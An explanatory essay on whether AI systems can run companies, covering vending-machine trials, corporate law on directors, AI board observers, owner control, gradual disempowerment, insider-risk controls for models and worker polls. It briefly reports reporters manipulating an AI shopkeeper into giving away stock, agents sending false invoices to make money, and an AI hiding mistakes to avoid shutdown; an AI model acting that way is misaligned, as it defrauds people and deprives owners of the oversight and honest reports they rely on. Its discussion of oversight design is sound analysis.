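The vending machines are the best example of an AI-run business that makes money. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs, says the best models could run them at a profit by the end of 2025. Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, told Fortune (2026) that after a year he didn't think humans could do much better. He has a commercial interest in this view, because Andon Labs now offers outsiders a platform, Pion, for handing businesses to AI agents.

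Vending is also one of the easiest kinds of retail. A fridge in an employer's lunchroom needs no shopfront or clerk, customers walk past it every day, and they ask for what they want. A bad order costs little and shows up within weeks. Claudius also benefited when Anthropic's staff grew tired of trying to trick it. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal had not tired of it, and they talked Claudius into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot. The profits are therefore evidence only that AI can run a simple business with quick feedback and reasonably honest customers.

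Skyfall AI has a more ambitious plan for its AI chief executive. It wants to buy a software company for up to $1 million and have the AI double the company's revenue in six months. Because the company would already have customers, the AI would not have to find the first ones, which most of the agents in the shorter trials failed to do. Skyfall has not published any results.

Doubling revenue in six months means growing by about 12% a month, which would be impressive if the company also stayed profitable. But a company can easily raise revenue by spending more than it gets back. If Skyfall's AI got 41 cents of sales for each dollar it spent, as Fable did in MMM-Bench, adding $500,000 in revenue would cost about $1.2 million, more than the price of the company. Profit after model fees and the wages of everyone who helped would be a better measure, especially a year later, when customers have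 had time to cancel. One company could also double its revenue by luck, so Skyfall would need to buy several or compare its purchase with similar firms that kept their human managers.

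## Who can hold authority and answer for losses

Skyfall plans to give its AI control of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations at the company it buys. According to PYMNTS, people will keep only the legal and regulatory work, such as signing the purchase documents, setting up bank accounts and filing taxes. That work may take only a few hours a month, but it includes the acts that legally require a person. An AI might therefore be unable to hold an executive's post even if it made better decisions than any executive.

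### Directors have to be people

Most large American companies register in Delaware. Under section 141 of the state's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company or directs the people who do. Each director must be "a natural person", meaning a human being, so neither software nor another company can be a director.

Chief executives and finance chiefs are officers, and section 142 does not require officers to be human. A company's bylaws or board can choose their titles and duties. The section seems to assume that officers are human, since it covers vacancies caused by death or resignation, but a board could probably call an AI its chief executive without breaking it.

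Giving an AI an executive's title would not make it answerable for anything. Software is not a legal person, so it can't own property, owe duties to shareholders or be sued. A court would probably treat it as equipment and hold the people who put it in charge responsible. A listed company is even less able to put an AI in charge, because a human must certify its accounts.

In Britain, the *Companies Act 2006* requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. Human directors must be at least 16. The other directors can be companies or firms, according to the Act's official notes. An AI can't be a director itself, but a British company could appoint one person and two companies that each run an AI, and the AIs could in effect outvote the person. Parliament has passed a stricter rule that would require all directors to be human unless regulations allowed an exception,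 but it is in force only for limited purposes.

Before 2006, Britain did not restrict the appointment of companies as directors. American law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson want the law to let a service company act as another company's whole board, and think the rule that directors must be human prevents a useful experiment (Oxford Law Blogs, 2017). Their proposal would also let a supplier of AI take a board seat. Shareholders would then have someone to sue, and a large supplier could pay more than any individual director. But a company cannot go to prison, and the supplier could hold the seat through a subsidiary with almost no assets.

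### How far a board can delegate

A Delaware board can delegate almost all its authority to committees of directors, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*. A committee can't change the bylaws or approve a merger that shareholders must vote on. Section 141 doesn't stop a board from telling its officers to follow an AI's choices within a budget.

A company's founding document can give the board's powers to someone else, but section 141 allows this only for a "person or persons". A small company can do without a board. Delaware Code's *Management by stockholders* (2020) lets the shareholders of a "close corporation" manage it themselves, but they then carry the liabilities of directors. Owners who abolish the board to make room for an AI would therefore take on the board's responsibilities.

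Delaware law also gives boards a reason to keep a human executive. The law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, reports from its officers and employees, or outside experts the company chose with reasonable care. A court might count an AI's forecast as one of the company's records, but a cautious lawyer would still want an officer to read it and present it to the board, even if the officer added nothing.

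Directors who delegate work must still oversee it. In a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark, a Delaware court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. They also must not knowingly ignore its warnings. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. A board that puts an AI in charge would need regular reports on what the AI has committed the firm to, and someone to investigate when those reports look wrong.

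This is a low standard. Directors break it only by acting in bad faith, so those who honestly tried to make a weak system work will usually not be liable. Courts also presume that directors made their business decisions honestly and with adequate information. If opening the second factory two years too early costs the firm $21 million, the directors will normally owe the shareholders nothing, whoever chose the date.

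Executives bear less liability now than people assume when they argue that AI can't run a firm because it can't bear liability. Executives can face a lawsuit or prison, but mainly for fraud and neglect.

### Three AI "executives"

Several companies have announced that an AI holds a senior post. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had put an algorithm called VITAL on its board. VITAL analysed data such as the funding, patents and clinical trials of biotechnology companies. It was not legally a director, and the firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, later said it had observer status. He said the human board members had agreed not to invest in a company unless VITAL supported the investment. This let VITAL block investments, but only people could make them, and people decided what kind of firm to run.

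NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games company, named an AI called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary in 2022. NetDragon described Tang Yu's work as speeding up the flow of tasks, supplying data for daily decisions and helping to manage risk. A middle manager could do all of these tasks. NetDragon's human directors stayed in place, and the announcement did not give Tang Yu the final say over the company's investments.

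International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, added an AI observer called Aiden Insight to its board in 2024. Aiden Insight analyses data for the directors during meetings and has no vote.

VITAL seems to have had the most power over strategy of the three, although Tang Yu has the grandest title. An algorithm with a veto can greatly shape a firm even if people approve each purchase, particularly if it favours familiar kinds of company, as Bonelli found venture capitalists did when they used machine learning.

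### What owners can't give away

Owners don't have to make any decisions, and even a child can own shares through a trust. The rules for directors therefore don't stop owners from delegating to AI. The hard part is working out how much an owner can delegate and still be in control.

In 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined the owner of an asset as whoever holds the right to decide what contracts about it leave open. No contract can cover everything. A contract to build the factory might fix its size, price and completion date, but not what happens if a rival offers to rent half of it. Grossman and Hart call the right to decide in such cases a residual right of control.

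An owner can let an AI make these decisions too, as long as she can take that power back. Suppose a family tells an AI to earn as much as possible over twenty years, keep 400 jobs in the town and never borrow more than $50 million. The AI then chooses the products, the factory site, the bank and the managers. The family still has control in Grossman and Hart's sense, because it can change these instructions or replace the AI.

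The family would lose that control if it gave up the power to set the AI's aim, to limit the risks it takes, or to dismiss it. If the AI could change its own aim, it might decide that the 400 jobs were not worth keeping, and the family would have no agreed standard for calling this a failure. If it could choose how much risk to take, it could risk the whole firm, though only the family would lose money. And if nobody could dismiss the AI, the family could not enforce its other instructions. This list follows from asking what control the family would have left without each power, and does not appear in Grossman and Hart.

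Their theory also implies a risk in renting an AI executive. Suppose a firm spends $2 million connecting its systems to one supplier's AI, which saves the firm $3 million. The supplier can then threaten to withdraw the AI unless it gets a share of the savings. If they split the savings equally, the firm gets $1.5 million and loses $500,000 overall, so a firm that foresees this won't invest. If the firm could run its own copy of the model or switch suppliers cheaply, it would keep the full $3 million and gain $1 million.

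So an owner who rents an AI from a company that can withdraw or change it has given up some residual control, whatever instructions the AI follows. An owner who relies on a human executive also gives up some control, because the executive might resign, but the AI company could withdraw its system from a thousand firms on the same day.

### When control exists only on paper

Owners can keep every legal power and still decide little. An owner who understands none of the proposals she receives will approve what her staff recommend. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) cites the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who showed in 1997 that real authority often belongs to the subordinates who control daily operations and information.

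A simplified version of Aghion and Tirole's model shows why owners may let this happen. Let *B* be the value to the owner of the best available project, and *E* the chance that she investigates well enough to find it herself. Otherwise she accepts the AI's proposal, which is the right one with probability α and worth nothing to her if it is wrong. Her average gain is

*B* × [*E* + (1 − *E*) × α].

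Fully investigating every proposal is therefore worth *B* × (1 − α) more per project than never investigating. If the best project is worth $10 million, that comes to $2 million when the AI is right 80% of the time and $100,000 when it is right 99% of the time. If a full investigation costs $200,000, the owner should pay for it in the first case but not in the second.

So as the AI improves, a sensible owner investigates less and the AI gains real authority. This benefits the owner while the 99% figure holds, but an owner who stopped checking years ago may not notice if the market changes and the figure falls to 80%.

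*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this worry to whole societies. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), contrasts a gradual loss of human influence with the abrupt AI takeovers that safety researchers usually discuss. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because institutions depend on them as workers, customers and voters. As AI becomes a cheaper alternative in these roles, competition pushes institutions to use it, and people lose influence even if no AI rebels. Elections and shareholder votes can continue, but the votes have less effect on what happens.

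A firm's owners now rely on informal checks by staff, who may refuse an illegal order, leak a scandal or warn them that the chief executive is hiding something. If AI agents replace those staff, the owners would lose these checks and may learn about the firm only from the system they are supposed to control. They could insist on more human review, but rivals that skip it might act faster and cost less to run.

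Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, finds the economic part of this argument unconvincing. He points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people will still own capital even if their labour is worth nothing. AI can invest that capital for them, unless a misaligned AI sabotages the arrangement. He accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so he thinks most people could lose economic power, but to the owners of firms rather than to machines.

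Kulveit has replied that an institution can collect income in someone's name while giving them little say over it. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects revenue in the name of a king who no longer decides how to spend it. The comparison is less worrying than it seems, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution and knew they were losing it.

For a single firm, much of this dispute depends on what it would cost to dismiss the AI. In Delaware, holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove the directors, with or without cause, and a new board can switch off the software. But suppose the firm makes a profit of $10 million a month, and rebuilding a human management team would halve that for six months. Dismissing the AI would then cost $30 million, so the owners would lose less by keeping one that was costing them $20 million. They could lower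 the cost of dismissal by keeping a second supplier ready or retaining a few managers who still know how to run the firm. Both precautions cost money even in years when the AI performs well, so owners under pressure from rivals may drop them.

### Whose interests come first

A human chief executive may want things that the owners don't. At $16 million a year, the second factory is worth about $7 million to the firm. Suppose the chief executive will retire in two years and gets a bonus of 1% of each year's profit, and the factory will reduce profit by $10 million in each of those years. She would lose $200,000 by building it and gain nothing, so she has a reason to find fault with the plan. Boards try to prevent this by paying executives in shares that they must hold for years.

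An AI has no retirement to plan for and needs no bonus, but it can make the same mistake if the owners set the wrong aim. An AI told to maximise this year's profit would also reject the factory, every time. Agents told to make as much money as possible have already sent strangers false invoices. An AI may also favour the company that supplies it. If that company sells computing too, owners would want to check any plan to buy a lot more of it.

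Executives have another conflict of interest when deciding whether to automate their own jobs. Merritt and colleagues ran an experiment with about 2,000 British and American managers, mostly in middle management. Some watched a two-minute video about evidence that AI displaces workers, while a control group watched one with general facts about AI companies. Those who saw the displacement video became less willing to adopt or promote AI, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, and about two in three scored below the control group's average. A third video, about evidence that AI raises productivity, had no significant effect on average.

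This fits the idea that managers protect their own jobs, but they could also have been thinking of their staff. The displacement video also made them see smaller benefits and greater risks in AI. The experiment measured intentions minutes after the video, not behaviour at work.

Merritt and colleagues cite more direct evidence from football factories in Pakistan. Workers there misinformed the owners about a technology that would have cut costs, and few factories adopted it. A chief executive is much better placed to misinform owners, because the board depends on her for information. Owners could reduce her temptation to do so by promising her a generous payment if they replace her with AI, or by having someone else run the AI trial.

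Owners can deter people with some punishments that don't work on AI. Suppose an executive could make $1 million by hiding a loss, with a 20% chance of being caught. Even if she cares only about money, a penalty of more than $5 million should deter her, because the expected penalty would exceed the gain. An AI has no money or freedom to lose. The owners can switch it off to prevent further harm, but this deters the AI only if it cares about staying on, and an AI that did care would have a reason to hide its mistakes.

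They could try to make the supplier pay instead, but software contracts often limit damages to roughly a year's fees. For a large firm's AI executive, that might be $600,000, less than 3% of the $21 million loss from opening the factory too early. A human executive is unlikely to repay such a loss either.

### The AI as an insider

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that firms should handle AI models much as they already handle powerful employees. He says any capable insider can make mistakes or be compromised, even without bad intentions. Nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data, so he wants firms to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

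In practice, the controls on what a model can access and do must sit outside the model, where it can't change them. The system must record every important action in a form that people can read and the model can't alter. No model should check its own work, and important results should not depend on a single model. Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to stop any model mid-task. He warns that if one opaque model monitors another, a firm may end up with only "nested black boxes".

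Nadella has a commercial interest in this advice, since Microsoft sells tools for managing and securing AI agents. The advice rules out an AI with full control of a firm, but it allows one that makes decisions within limits.

An emergency brake can stop a model that is deleting customer records and save the remaining ones, but it can't cancel a ten-year lease the model has already signed. For strategic commitments, owners would therefore still need skilled reviewers to approve the AI's plans in advance. Complete records wouldn't remove that need, because they would show why the AI expected $16 million a year from the factory but not whether it was right.

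### Working for an AI

Most Americans don't want an AI as their boss. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 80% of 1,397 adults said they would be unwilling to take a job where an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules, while 15% said they would be willing. Among Generation Z, 82% were unwilling, according to HCAMag's *Workers Are Using A.I. They Don't Trust*.

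Familiarity with AI may make workers more willing to be managed by it. In YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30 say they have had an*, 14% of workers who never use AI tools would let AI assign their daily tasks, and 8% would let it judge their performance. Workers who do use AI were more willing. But use doesn't always bring trust. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 44% of employed adults use AI for work, up from 32% in late 2024, while many people worry about it making important decisions unsupervised.

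The people who might install an AI boss are more enthusiastic about the idea than those who would work for one. TechRadar's *A third of workers believe having an AI boss would make them more productive* reports a survey of 600 British employees by Careerminds, a careers company. About 37% thought an AI boss would raise their productivity and 26% thought it would lower it, while 64% of directors and more senior people expected a gain. Nearly three quarters of employees preferred performance feedback from a human.

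Polls are a rough guide to what people would do for a wage. Ride-hailing drivers already take their assignments from software, and Andon Labs found clerks and baristas who would work for an AI. If 15% of a city's 10,000 suitable workers would accept an AI supervisor, a firm that needs 200 workers could hire them all from those 1,500, but a firm that needs 3,000 would have to persuade others, probably by paying more.

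There is less evidence about AI at the top of a firm. *Who should lead in the age of AI?* (Sandle, 2026) describes Canadians as cautious about AI executives and suggests that replacing human executives entirely could harm a firm's reputation more than it benefits the firm. That could happen to a famous company, but many customers don't know who runs the firms they buy from.

Most employees of a large firm rarely deal with its chief executive but deal with their supervisor every day. If they object mainly to taking orders and criticism from a machine, they might mind AI choosing a factory site less than AI deciding who works on Saturday. Public opinion may therefore protect middle managers more than chief executives, the reverse of the effect that Dorsey and others expect AI to have.
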